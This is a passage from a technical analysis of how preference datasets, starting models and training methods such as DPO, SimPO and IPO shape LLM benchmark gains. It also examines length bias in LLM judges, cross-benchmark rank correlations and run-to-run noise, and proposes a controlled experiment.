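If the scores in ActiveUltraFeedback are raw win rates, longer answers could account for a good part of the largest gains. Publishing the average answer length before and after DPO, along with both the raw and length-controlled win rates, would show whether they do.

### Would people prefer these answers too?

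A good answer to an everyday request is usually clear, complete and easy to read, and none of the other three benchmarks measures this. If DPO turns a model's terse answers into proper explanations, a higher AlpacaEval 2 score is justified. Length control can discount too much, because some of the extra length may be information the user wanted.

There is also evidence that the benchmark's results agree with human judgements. *RainbowPO* reports that the developers checked the original version against 20,000 human annotations. Dubois and colleagues compared the length-controlled version's ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on people's votes. The rank correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the raw win rate. The 0.98 was the highest they knew of for any automatic benchmark, although the improvement over the raw win rate fell just short of statistical significance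 (p = 0.07).

That result, from 2024, doesn't settle the question for DPO. A benchmark can rank 38 different models correctly and still mismeasure the difference between two versions of one model, especially if training has changed the features that mislead the judge. Dubois and colleagues warn of this themselves. A feature such as length may predict what people like at first but become less reliable once developers optimise for the score. They also warn that Arena's voters may pay more attention to surface features than to accuracy, so some of the agreement could come from biases that people and LLM judges share.

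Despite this, researchers still use AlpacaEval 2, including in ActiveUltraFeedback, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. LLM judges also score similar chat tests such as ArenaHard, so a gain on several of them could still reflect a preference common to such judges. A much better check would be to ask people to compare answers from before and after DPO without telling them which is which. If the researchers chose pairs of similar length, they could also see whether people's preference for the trained model depended on its longer answers.

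## Where do the benchmarks disagree, and what does an average hide?

Scores change more on AlpacaEval 2 than on the other three benchmarks, but all four could still agree on which preference datasets are better. The ActiveUltraFeedback results can be used to check this because Melikidze and colleagues trained the same starting model on ten datasets, one for each of their nine selection rules and one with UltraFeedback's original pairs. The table ranks the datasets by score change, with 1 for the largest gain. Tied datasets get the average of their ranks.

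| Dataset | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| DeltaUCB | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.5 |
| DeltaQwen | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Random | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| UltraFeedback's original pairs | 6 | 8 | 4 | 5.5 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | 7 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| InfoMax | 8 | 10 | 9.5 | 7 |
| DTS | 9 | 7 | 9.5 | 3 |
| MaxMinLCB | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

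Spearman's rank correlation turns two of these columns into one number. It is 1 if two benchmarks put the datasets in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* datasets without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where *d* is the difference between a dataset's two ranks. For TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2, the squared differences add up to 28, so ρ is 1 − 168/990, or 0.83. GSM8K and IFEval have ties, which call for a slightly different formula but barely change the result.

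| Pair of benchmarks | All ten datasets | Without MaxMin |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K and TruthfulQA | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| IFEval and GSM8K | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| IFEval and AlpacaEval 2 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| IFEval and TruthfulQA | 0.16 | 0.59 |

IFEval agrees least with the other benchmarks, but much of its disagreement with TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2 comes from one dataset, MaxMin, which ranked first on TruthfulQA and last on IFEval. Excluding MaxMin, IFEval still agrees least with the others, but its scores no longer look unrelated to theirs.

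With only ten datasets, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation above 0.65 or below −0.65 by chance about once in 20 tries. The datasets also aren't independent, since they all use the same prompts and starting model, and nine of them draw on the same pool of answers.

Chance variation also affects ranks on IFEval more than on most other benchmarks. The ten datasets' scores span only 6.6 points on IFEval, compared with 29.6 on AlpacaEval 2, so a small change in one score can move a dataset several places. DRTS ranks first on IFEval, but its average over five repeated runs would tie it with two others for fourth. Such variation usually makes two benchmarks look less related than they are.

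### Do TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2 measure the same thing?

The correlation of 0.83 comes mostly from the difference between two groups of datasets. The four rules that produce wide quality gaps (MaxMin, DRTS, DeltaUCB and DeltaQwen) take the top four places on both AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA. Within that group, the two rankings have little in common, and DeltaQwen is first on AlpacaEval 2 but last of the four on TruthfulQA.

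A common cause is therefore enough to explain why the scores agree. Pairs with a wide gap change the model more, which affects both scores. The correlation can't show whether the extra change is better knowledge of which claims are false or a fuller, more careful style that happens to help on both tests.

IFEval may agree less with the other benchmarks because the judge was poor at checking exact constraints and few of UltraFeedback's prompts seem to contain any. If the prompts are the main reason, agreement should improve when more of them contain constraints.

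### The same rules with other prompts

Melikidze and colleagues also trained on prompts from Skywork, from UltraFeedback and Skywork combined, and from Tulu 3. For each set they included the published preference pairs alongside the nine rules, so each set again gives ten datasets to rank.

| Pair of benchmarks | UltraFeedback | Skywork | Combined | Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
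| IFEval and GSM8K | 0.47 | −0.15 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| IFEval and AlpacaEval 2 | 0.26 | −0.08 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| IFEval and TruthfulQA | 0.16 | −0.15 | −0.04 | 0.62 |

TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2 always agree closely. IFEval doesn't agree with any other benchmark on the Skywork and combined prompts, but on Tulu 3's prompts it agrees with the others about as well as GSM8K does. The second explanation predicts this, because many of Tulu 3's prompts contain constraints. But this is only one set of prompts, and it is also the largest, so its size could be the reason instead.

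The DeltaQwen rule had the largest AlpacaEval 2 gain on all four sets of prompts, but its IFEval gain ranged from zero to 4.7 points. No rule led on IFEval on more than one set. DRTS did best on UltraFeedback's prompts and UltraFeedback's rule did best on Skywork's, while the published pairs beat all nine rules on the other two sets.

The training method also affects whether the benchmarks agree. When Melikidze and colleagues used SimPO instead of DPO on the UltraFeedback prompts, the correlation between IFEval and AlpacaEval 2 across the nine rules was −0.40. Rules that scored higher with AlpacaEval 2's LLM judge tended to score lower on IFEval's exact instructions.

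IFEval is not always the benchmark that disagrees most with the others. In the comparison of five public datasets by Djuhera and colleagues, TruthfulQA disagrees most for the Llama model. Its scores have a rank correlation of 0.1 with IFEval and 0.2 with GSM8K, while IFEval and GSM8K have a rank correlation of 0.5 with each other. This is largely because the code pairs came second on TruthfulQA and last on the other two. With only five datasets, these correlations are even less certain.

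### What the average rewards

Melikidze and colleagues summarise each dataset by its mean score change over the four benchmarks. This gives every percentage point the same weight, so the benchmark with the widest spread most affects the ranking. They acknowledge that AlpacaEval 2 dominates the mean, and describe its changes as an order of magnitude larger than the others. That is fair for GSM8K, where the four leading rules gained between a fifth and a thirteenth as much as on AlpacaEval 2, but gains on TruthfulQA were about half the size of those on AlpacaEval 2.

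The table compares the mean with two alternatives for seven of the datasets.

| Dataset | Mean change, four benchmarks | Mean change without AlpacaEval 2 | Average rank, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | +13.7 | +7.7 | 2.1 |
| DRTS | +12.7 | +8.3 | 2.1 |
| DeltaUCB | +12.0 | +6.7 | 3.6 |
| MaxMin | +11.1 | +5.2 | 5.0 |
| Random | +4.6 | +3.6 | 5.0 |
| UltraFeedback's original pairs | +3.7 | +4.0 | 5.9 |
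| UltraFeedback's rule | +3.6 | +2.5 | 6.8 |

On average, DeltaQwen leads DRTS by one point across all four benchmarks but trails it by 0.6 points when AlpacaEval 2 is excluded. Excluding AlpacaEval 2 also cuts MaxMin's mean gain by more than half. The last two rows differ by only 0.1 points in the first column, although UltraFeedback's original pairs did better on TruthfulQA and IFEval, and the newer answers did better on AlpacaEval 2.

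DeltaQwen's lead on the four-benchmark mean comes largely from AlpacaEval 2. DeltaQwen has the highest mean on three of the four sets of prompts, and MaxMin has the highest on Tulu 3's. Without AlpacaEval 2, each of the four wide-gap rules leads on one set: DRTS on UltraFeedback's prompts, DeltaQwen on Skywork's, DeltaUCB on the combination and MaxMin on Tulu 3's. Some of the margins are small.

It also makes TruthfulQA dominate the average. MaxMin's remaining mean of 5.2 combines a 15.0-point gain on TruthfulQA, a 2.2-point gain on GSM8K and a 1.6-point loss on IFEval. That mean isn't useful to someone who wants a model to follow instructions, because it hides the loss on IFEval.

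### Would ranks or scaling be fairer?

Averaging ranks gives each benchmark roughly equal influence, whatever the size of its score changes. On this measure, DeltaQwen and DRTS tie, and MaxMin drops to a tie with Random. But ranks discard the size of a difference. Random's 0.1-point lead over UltraFeedback's original pairs on TruthfulQA counts as one place, as does MaxMin's 0.7-point lead over DRTS. Adding another dataset to the comparison can also change a dataset's average rank.

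Another option is to divide each score change by the benchmark's noise, the standard deviation of its scores over repeated runs. Melikidze and colleagues provide several estimates, and the result depends on which one is used:

- Five runs of DRTS, each selecting its pairs again, had standard deviations of 0.9 points on GSM8K, 1.7 on IFEval, 1.0 on TruthfulQA and 0.7 on AlpacaEval 2. With these values, DeltaQwen's average is 16.8 and DRTS's is 15.1, and AlpacaEval 2 dominates even more than before.
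- Five training runs on UltraFeedback's original pairs with different seeds had standard deviations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.6. DRTS now leads by 51.4 to 50.4, because TruthfulQA's tiny noise makes that benchmark count for about 70% of its total.
- Five further runs with the same seed gave a standard deviation of 0.0 for TruthfulQA, so the division is impossible.

Benchmarks in an average shouldn't be weighted by how noisy their scores are. Measuring noise helps show whether a difference between scores is real, but a benchmark isn't more important because its scores are easy to reproduce. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice score, for example, is steady partly because the model doesn't write an answer.

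Reporting the scores separately is the best default, since four numbers are easy to read. A developer who needs a single number can choose weights to suit the model's purpose, preferably before seeing the results. Someone building a tool that must return data in a fixed format would give IFEval far more weight than the quarter it gets in a simple average. Publishing the separate scores as well lets others apply their own weights.

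### Do judged chat scores track facts and instructions?

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case against relying on chat scores from LLM judges. They studied Arena-Hard-Auto, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of an early GPT-4. They claim that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following.

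The world-knowledge and instruction-following scores each combine existing benchmarks that have known right answers. The instruction-following group consists of IFEval and a similar test from LiveBench. The table shows how the scores of three SFT models changed, in percentage points, after DPO on UltraFeedback.

| SFT data | Arena-Hard-Auto | Instruction following | World knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
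| Tulu | +8.1 | +0.7 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | +1.9 | −1.8 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −2.0 | −1.8 | +0.6 |

The judged score rose every time, while world knowledge fell. The instruction-following scores have margins of error of about 3.5 points, so none of their changes is clearly different from zero. In a second comparison, five preference-training methods all at least doubled the UltraChat model's Arena-Hard-Auto score but moved its instruction-following score by less than three points up or down. The table above is based on a judged score of 9.2 for the starting model, but the second comparison reports 4.4, with the same instruction-following and knowledge scores, so the size of the judged gain is uncertain.

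The "world knowledge" group also includes mathematics, coding and reasoning tests. The reported margins of error suggest that Feuer and colleagues weighted each test by its number of questions. If so, two large tests, MMLU-Pro and BBH, make up over 80% of the group's score, and a big change on one of the smaller mathematics tests would barely affect it.

Their claim of no correlation is also stronger than their own figures support. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto's correlation was 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes was 0.81. The ActiveUltraFeedback results point to a narrower conclusion. With DPO, AlpacaEval 2 agreed well with TruthfulQA and fairly well with GSM8K, but a high AlpacaEval 2 score was a poor guide to performance on IFEval.

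### What the judges reward

Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to rate answers on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness before giving an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts, because each judge gave all its ratings in one reply and may have adjusted its style rating to fit an answer it already preferred.

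A second experiment is more informative because the researchers edited the answers directly. They changed one aspect of their best-scoring model's responses and measured how much the judged score fell.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A judge that penalises a serious error so lightly is a poor guide to factual accuracy. But the comparison is uneven, since the sarcasm ran through the whole answer and the error could be a single line. In one published example, the error reverses advice about formatting data and leaves the rest of a long, detailed answer intact. A fairer test would spread the errors through the answer as widely as the sarcasm. Compression may also have removed information that the user needed. The results cover only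 Arena-Hard-Auto, and Feuer and colleagues warn against assuming that every judged benchmark has the same biases.

*Opening LLM Judges* (2026), which compares 50 judges on eight benchmarks, suggests that no single judge is best at everything. Mistral Small 24B agreed best with human votes from a chat arena. Qwen2.5 32B was best on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge recognises the correct answer. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork critic was best on the adversarial part of LLMBar, which tests whether a judge recognises the answer that follows the instructions. The winners may have led by small margins, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement with human votes as proof that a judge can recognise which answers are correct or follow instructions.

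Agreement with people can also hide biases that differ between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of the four judges it studied preferred longer answers, while the fourth, a Skywork judge, did not. Changing the judge could therefore reorder the datasets on a chat benchmark even if the models' answers stayed the same. The review *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adds that researchers have studied the consistency of judges' scores much more than whether the scores measure the intended quality.

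*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that LLM judges change their criteria when they see different pairs of answers to the same question. This happened substantially less when the judge wrote one set of criteria per question and applied it to every pair. That should make judged scores steadier, but it won't bring them closer to IFEval scores unless the criteria include the exact constraints and the judge can check them.

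## How much of a gain comes from the starting model and the training settings?

Most of the comparisons so far change only the preference pairs. Using the same pairs with different starting models and training settings shows how far a reported gain would carry over to another project. The largest set of results comes from Djuhera and colleagues, who trained eight starting models on the same five public datasets.

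### The same pairs on eight models

Two of the eight models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, had gone through SFT on the same example answers but responded very differently to DPO. For example, training on UltraFeedback lowered the Llama model's IFEval score but raised the Qwen model's. The table gives changes in percentage points for all eight models with three of the datasets.

| Starting model | TruthfulQA, TuluDPO | IFEval, TuluDPO | IFEval, HelpSteer | IFEval, code pairs |
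|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.9 | +7.9 | +1.5 | −2.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +2.8 | +10.0 | +2.1 | +3.0 |
| Apertus-8B | +2.1 | +7.0 | +6.4 | +1.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +7.3 | +4.5 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| SmolLM-3-3B | +8.1 | +1.7 | −4.1 | −7.1 |
| Instella-3B | +1.7 | +7.2 | +0.4 | −2.0 |
| SmolLM-2-1.7B | +4.8 | +1.4 | −5.1 | −7.8 |
| OLMo-2-1B | +2.3 | +12.1 | +4.6 | +2.8 |

TuluDPO led on both benchmarks for every model, but its lead on TruthfulQA was less than 0.1 points for Apertus-8B and OLMo-2-1B. UltraMix, the filtered mixture, beat TuluDPO on both benchmarks for all eight models, by 0.3 to 6.5 points on TruthfulQA.

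The dataset rankings below first place vary by model. HelpSteer came second on IFEval for Llama and Apertus but last for Qwen and OLMo-2-7B. The code pairs came second on TruthfulQA for Llama and Apertus but last for three other models. For the six models other than Llama and Qwen, the order of ORPO and UltraFeedback is unclear because the two datasets' overall averages are swapped between the paper's summary and its detailed results. Depending on which labels are right, UltraFeedback either lowered SmolLM-3-3B's IFEval score by 5.9 points or raised it by 1.3.

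Eight models and five datasets give 40 score changes on each benchmark. Some models gain more than others whatever the dataset, and some datasets give larger gains whatever the model. What remains comes from particular combinations that do better or worse than expected, and from chance. An analysis of variance, which divides up the squared differences from the overall average, gives these shares:

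| Source of the variation | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 53% |
| Dataset | 30% | 34% |
| Particular combinations, and chance | 40% | 13% |

The starting model matters about as much as the dataset for TruthfulQA scores, and more than the dataset for IFEval scores. Swapping the ORPO and UltraFeedback labels on the six models changes each share by at most two percentage points.

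The model's share is probably a little too high. All five changes for a model are measured from the same baseline score, so if that score happened to be low, all five gains look larger. Three of the models also had different DPO settings, because Djuhera and colleagues followed each developer's recommendations. But the other five models, including Llama and Qwen, had the same learning rate, β, batch size and number of passes through the data. Their average IFEval changes over the five datasets still ranged from −2.8 points for SmolLM-3-3B to +5.5 for Qwen.

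### Correcting labels helped Llama and Qwen in different ways

The Llama model's TruthfulQA gains from removing pairs with disputed labels were some of the best evidence that correct labels matter for this benchmark. Djuhera and colleagues also ran the test on Qwen, with these changes compared with training on the full datasets:

| Dataset | TruthfulQA, Llama | TruthfulQA, Qwen | MATH, Llama | MATH, Qwen |
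|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | +4.5 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +6.3 |
| ORPO | +4.6 | +0.1 | +1.6 | +0.9 |
| UltraFeedback | +4.5 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +1.9 |
| HelpSteer | +0.8 | +0.2 | +1.3 | +2.1 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | +1.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +2.7 |

Every change is positive, so removing disputed pairs seems worthwhile for both models. But the large gain is on TruthfulQA for the Llama model and on MATH for Qwen. Geng and colleagues found a similar gain from better labels, but their starting model was also built on Llama-3.1-8B, so their result doesn't show whether the large TruthfulQA gain extends to other starting models.

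Much of the evidence on truthfulness comes from a single starting model, the SFT version of Tulu 3, which is a Llama-3.1-8B model. ActiveUltraFeedback, the delta learning experiments and the tests of chosen-answer quality by Pan and colleagues all use it. TruthfulQA scores change unusually easily on this kind of model, and even preference pairs made of computer programs raised one score by 9.3 points. Gains of 10 to 15 points in those studies may be much smaller on a model like Qwen.

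### Why do starting models respond differently?

The extra room that a weaker model has to improve explains little of the difference in gains here. Before training on TuluDPO, the Llama model scored 4.8 points below the Qwen model on TruthfulQA, and afterwards it scored 2.3 points above it. More room to improve could explain why Llama caught up, but not why it overtook Qwen. Across the eight models, the correlation between the starting score and the gain from TuluDPO is −0.1 on TruthfulQA and close to zero on IFEval. On GSM8K it is −0.5, partly because OLMo-2-1B started lowest and gained most, at 13.2 points.

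Another explanation is that earlier fine-tuning has already taught the model what the pairs would teach it. For example, a model that went through SFT on many prompts with word limits might learn little from preference pairs about word limits. This may explain some of the differences among the other six models, which went through SFT on different data. It does not explain the contrast between Llama and Qwen well, because their SFT data and almost all their SFT settings were the same. Their differences must come mainly from pre-training, the stage before SFT in which each model learned from a large body of text. Qwen scored far higher than Llama on MATH even after SFT on the same data.

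The third possibility is that the answers in the pairs are close to what one model would write and far from what another would. If a model would almost never write either answer in a pair, training can widen the gap between their probabilities without much changing the answers it does write.

Sun and colleagues compared UltraFeedback's answers with answers from the model being trained and found that which worked better depended on the model. They then gave each model a second round of DPO. The table shows the change in AlpacaEval 2 score from that round, in percentage points.

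| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's answers | UltraFeedback's answers | +0.1 | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| UltraFeedback's answers | The model's own answers | +12.8 | +12.5 | −1.1 |
| The model's own answers | UltraFeedback's answers | +2.3 | +8.5 | +1.5 |

Zephyr is the most informative case because one round of training on UltraFeedback's answers changed which answers helped it more. UltraFeedback's answers helped far more than Zephyr's own in the first round, but after that round, Zephyr's own answers added 12.5 points and UltraFeedback's added only 3.0. When the first round used Zephyr's own answers, UltraFeedback's were still the better choice for the second.

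Sun and colleagues give a two-stage explanation in which variety matters first and quality later. This is partly circular, because they place a model in the first stage if outside answers help it more than its own do. To avoid this, they propose a test that estimates whether the outside answers or the model's own are closer to those the preference labels favour.

Answer length may explain part of the result. Zephyr's answers were short before DPO and more than doubled in length after one round on UltraFeedback. Llama's answers were already that long, and UltraFeedback made them shorter. The outside answers may therefore have taught Zephyr mainly to write fuller answers, which Llama already did. The scores are length-controlled, but they can still rise if the fuller answers are also better.

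The study has no TruthfulQA or IFEval scores, so it can't show why UltraFeedback raised IFEval scores for Qwen but not for Llama. Researchers could investigate this by calculating the average log-probability per token that each starting model assigns to the answers in each dataset, then checking whether models gain more from answers to which they already assign higher probability.

### Two training runs on nearly the same Llama model

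Melikidze and colleagues started from the released SFT version of Tulu 3, and Djuhera and colleagues trained their own version from the same base model and SFT data. Both starting models score about 46.8 on TruthfulQA, and their scores differ by 0.4 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on IFEval. Both teams trained with DPO on the Tulu 3 pairs (TuluDPO) and on UltraFeedback's original pairs.

| Benchmark | Tulu 3 pairs, Melikidze and colleagues | Tulu 3 pairs, Djuhera and colleagues | UltraFeedback, Melikidze and colleagues | UltraFeedback, Djuhera and colleagues |
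|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +4.6 | +9.9 | +5.5 | +3.4 |
| IFEval | +6.9 | +7.9 | +2.5 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K | +3.7 | +3.3 | +3.9 | +2.3 |

Both teams found that the Tulu 3 pairs are much better than UltraFeedback for IFEval. On TruthfulQA, UltraFeedback is slightly ahead in one study, but the Tulu 3 pairs are far ahead in the other. Stronger training in one study can't fully explain this difference, because it should have increased that team's gains with both datasets.

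The training settings differed in almost every respect:

| Setting | Melikidze and colleagues | Djuhera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | Low-rank adapters only | Apparently all |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0000005 |
| Passes through the data | 3 | 1 |
| Pairs per update | 32 | 128 |
| β | 0.1 | 5, with a length-normalised loss |
| Origin of the settings | A search on UltraFeedback | The Tulu 3 project |

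On UltraFeedback, these settings give about 5,700 model updates in the first study and 480 in the second. The learning rates are also 40 times apart, but they aren't directly comparable because low-rank adapters usually need a higher rate. Adapters leave the original weights alone. For each matrix of weights *W*, training learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and adds their product:

$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r}\,BA.$$

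Here *r* is the rank, which limits how complicated the change can be, and *a* is a scaling constant. Melikidze and colleagues used a rank of 64 and an *a* of 16. At that rank, training adjusts about 524,000 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, or 3% of the full 16.8 million. This saves memory and may also keep the model closer to its starting point.

The two values of β look very different but can have the same effect. In the notation used earlier, the length-normalised loss is

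$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\frac{\Delta_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Delta_l}{|y_l|}\right)\right).$$

If both answers have 50 tokens, a β of 5 here is equivalent to 0.1 in the ordinary loss. If both have 500 tokens, it is equivalent to 0.01, and the model has to shift ten times as far to reach the same loss. Long answers therefore keep changing the model for longer than they would under the ordinary loss with β at 0.1. The ordinary loss adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so it is not length-normalised, although Djuhera and colleagues describe DPO as inherently so.

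The two studies may disagree about TruthfulQA because their training settings came from different sources. Melikidze and colleagues chose their settings by searching on UltraFeedback, and found that UltraFeedback did better. Djuhera and colleagues took theirs from the Tulu 3 project, and found that the Tulu 3 pairs did better. With only two studies this could be a coincidence, but it is a good reason to tune the settings separately for each dataset before comparing the datasets.

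The two teams may also have used different copies of UltraFeedback or different evaluation code, but these explanations look less likely. Melikidze and colleagues used a copy with the benchmark questions removed. If Djuhera and colleagues' copy still contained the TruthfulQA questions, the leak should have raised their score, yet their gain was smaller. Djuhera and colleagues ran the benchmarks with the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used software package. Different code would probably have given different TruthfulQA scores before DPO as well, but those scores agree. The starting IFEval scores differ slightly, so different code is harder to rule out on that benchmark.

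The published results can't show which setting matters most. To find out, researchers could start with one team's recipe and swap in the other team's settings one at a time. Melikidze and colleagues could also help without any new training by publishing the scores for the DPO settings they tried and rejected.

### DPO, IPO and SimPO on the same pairs

The choice of training method can matter more than these settings. Melikidze and colleagues trained the same starting model five times with each of DPO, SimPO and IPO (identity preference optimisation). The table shows the average changes in percentage points.

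| Method | TruthfulQA | IFEval | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +5.6 | +2.0 | +3.9 | +2.8 |
| SimPO | +5.8 | +1.9 | +3.3 | +27.3 |
| IPO | +4.0 | +3.5 | +4.8 | +30.4 |

DPO, SimPO and IPO give similar results on three benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO and IPO raised the score about ten times as much as DPO did, a difference far larger than the variation between repeated runs. Melikidze and colleagues very probably used the same pairs for all three methods, but they name the dataset, cleaned UltraFeedback, only at the start of these tests and don't explicitly confirm it for SimPO and IPO.

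The losses suggest why SimPO and IPO could move the model further. IPO, in its original form, replaces DPO's logistic curve with a squared error:

$$\left(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)^2.$$

It pushes the difference between the two changes towards a fixed target, which is 50 for the λ of 0.01 used here. With β at 0.1, DPO pushes on a pair with less than 1% of its full force once the difference reaches 50.

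SimPO, which has no reference model, uses

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

with β at 2.0 and the margin γ at 1.2. A pair keeps more than half its force until the chosen answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by 0.6. For two answers of 300 tokens, that is a total difference of 180. Both methods could therefore change the model more than DPO did, even with a quarter of its learning rate and one pass through the data instead of three.

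### How much credit does pair selection deserve?

Melikidze and colleagues also trained with all three methods on the datasets from their nine pair selection rules, so the pairs are the same in this comparison. The table shows the changes in AlpacaEval 2. The first four rules are the ones that produce wide quality gaps.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | +28.9 | +41.6 | +46.0 |
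| DRTS | +25.9 | +44.1 | +51.4 |
| DeltaUCB | +28.1 | +33.3 | +50.9 |
| DeltaQwen | +31.6 | +27.5 | +43.5 |
| Random | +7.7 | +41.5 | +49.6 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | +7.2 | +41.5 | +56.8 |
| InfoMax | +2.0 | −8.2 | +3.7 |
| DTS | +3.7 | +48.0 | +53.6 |
| MaxMinLCB | +2.7 | +1.3 | +2.0 |

With DPO, the four wide-gap rules gained 28.6 points on average, almost 21 more than Random. They gained about 5 points less than Random with IPO, and slightly less than Random with SimPO. Random with SimPO gained much more than any rule did with DPO.

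The gain from pair selection depends on the training method. Replacing random pairs with DRTS pairs added 18.2 points with DPO but only 1.8 with SimPO. Replacing DPO with SimPO added 41.9 points on random pairs and 25.5 on DRTS pairs.

The pattern is similar but smaller on TruthfulQA, where the wide-gap rules gained 8.4 points more than Random with DPO, 1.4 more with SimPO and 2.2 less with IPO. The methods gave close results on UltraFeedback's original pairs but not on random pairs from newer models, which raised TruthfulQA by 5.6 points with DPO, 11.3 with IPO and 13.3 with SimPO. The same random pairs lowered IFEval by 9.9 points with IPO, so a method that produces a larger gain on one benchmark can lower the score on another.

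Pair selection still matters for IPO and SimPO, because MaxMinLCB produced almost no gain with any method. DTS gained around 50 points with IPO and SimPO, although its answers have nearly the same average ratings as MaxMinLCB's and an average gap only 0.09 points wider. The size of the gap can't easily explain the difference in gains. The two rules may differ in how varied their pairs are, or in how often the same models supply the better answer.

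The comparison also puts DPO at a disadvantage. Melikidze and colleagues list 12 combinations of settings for DPO (one of three learning rates, one of two values of β and one of two numbers of training passes), compared with 32 for IPO and 96 for SimPO. They chose the settings by the benchmark scores themselves, so the methods with more combinations had more chances of getting a high AlpacaEval 2 score. The three learning rates for DPO also differed by a factor of at least 20 from one to the next, so the best value may lie between them.

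Geng and colleagues got a far larger AlpacaEval 2 gain from the original Tulu 3 pairs, which suggests that DPO can do much better, although scoring differences may account for some of the difference. Wide gaps may have partly made up for DPO settings that got little out of ordinary pairs. If so, better settings would shrink the advantage of DRTS and DeltaQwen on the same data.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

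A better experiment would train each of several starting models on each of several datasets and give each combination the same amount of tuning. Four datasets would be enough to start with: UltraFeedback's original pairs, the Tulu 3 pairs, and the Random and DRTS pairs from one pool of answers. Cutting each to 60,000 pairs would keep differences in size from affecting the result.

The starting models should be chosen so that the effects of pre-training and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can be measured separately. Comparing Llama and Qwen models trained on the same SFT data would show the effect of pre-training, and adding a second Llama model trained on different SFT data would show the effect of SFT. OLMo-2-7B could be the fourth model, to check whether the results hold for another model family.

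Researchers would try the same 12 DPO settings on each of the 16 combinations, choose the one that scores best on questions outside the benchmarks, and repeat that run with five seeds. They should tune each combination separately, because settings chosen for one dataset may favour it over the others. Repeated runs would separate real differences between combinations from chance, which the 40 single runs by Djuhera and colleagues can't do.

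If a dataset scored highest on every starting model after the training settings were tuned, its advantage would come from its preference pairs. If it scored highest only with the original settings, its pairs would be easier to train on but not more informative. Such a dataset would still be useful to a developer who can do only one training run. Repeating the experiment with SimPO would show whether the ranking of the datasets depends on DPO.

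The design needs 272 DPO training runs. Djuhera and colleagues report 11 GPU hours for one pass of the Llama model through TuluDPO, so a pass through 60,000 similar pairs would take about 2.4 GPU hours. If every run made one pass, the total would be roughly 660 GPU hours, or 5,300 if the 11 hours refer to their whole eight-GPU machine. Settings with three passes would add to this total, as would running the benchmarks. It would still be small compared with the roughly 200,000 GPU hours that ActiveUltraFeedback used in all.

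## How large must a difference be before it counts?

In ActiveUltraFeedback, DRTS's 5.0-point gain on IFEval shrank to an average of 2.5 over five repeats. A reported gain depends partly on chance, because training and building the preference pairs both have random elements. The benchmark also has a limited number of questions, and a different set of similar questions would give a different score.

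### Repeating the training and the pair selection

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the pairs. Melikidze and colleagues trained their starting model on UltraFeedback's original pairs five times with different seeds, then five times with the same seed. Runs with the same seed still don't produce identical models, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

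Each DRTS and DeltaUCB run also repeated the pair selection, so it used a somewhat different dataset. The table gives the standard deviations over five runs, in percentage points.

| What the researchers repeated | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, different seeds | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Training, same seed | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
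| DRTS selection and training | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
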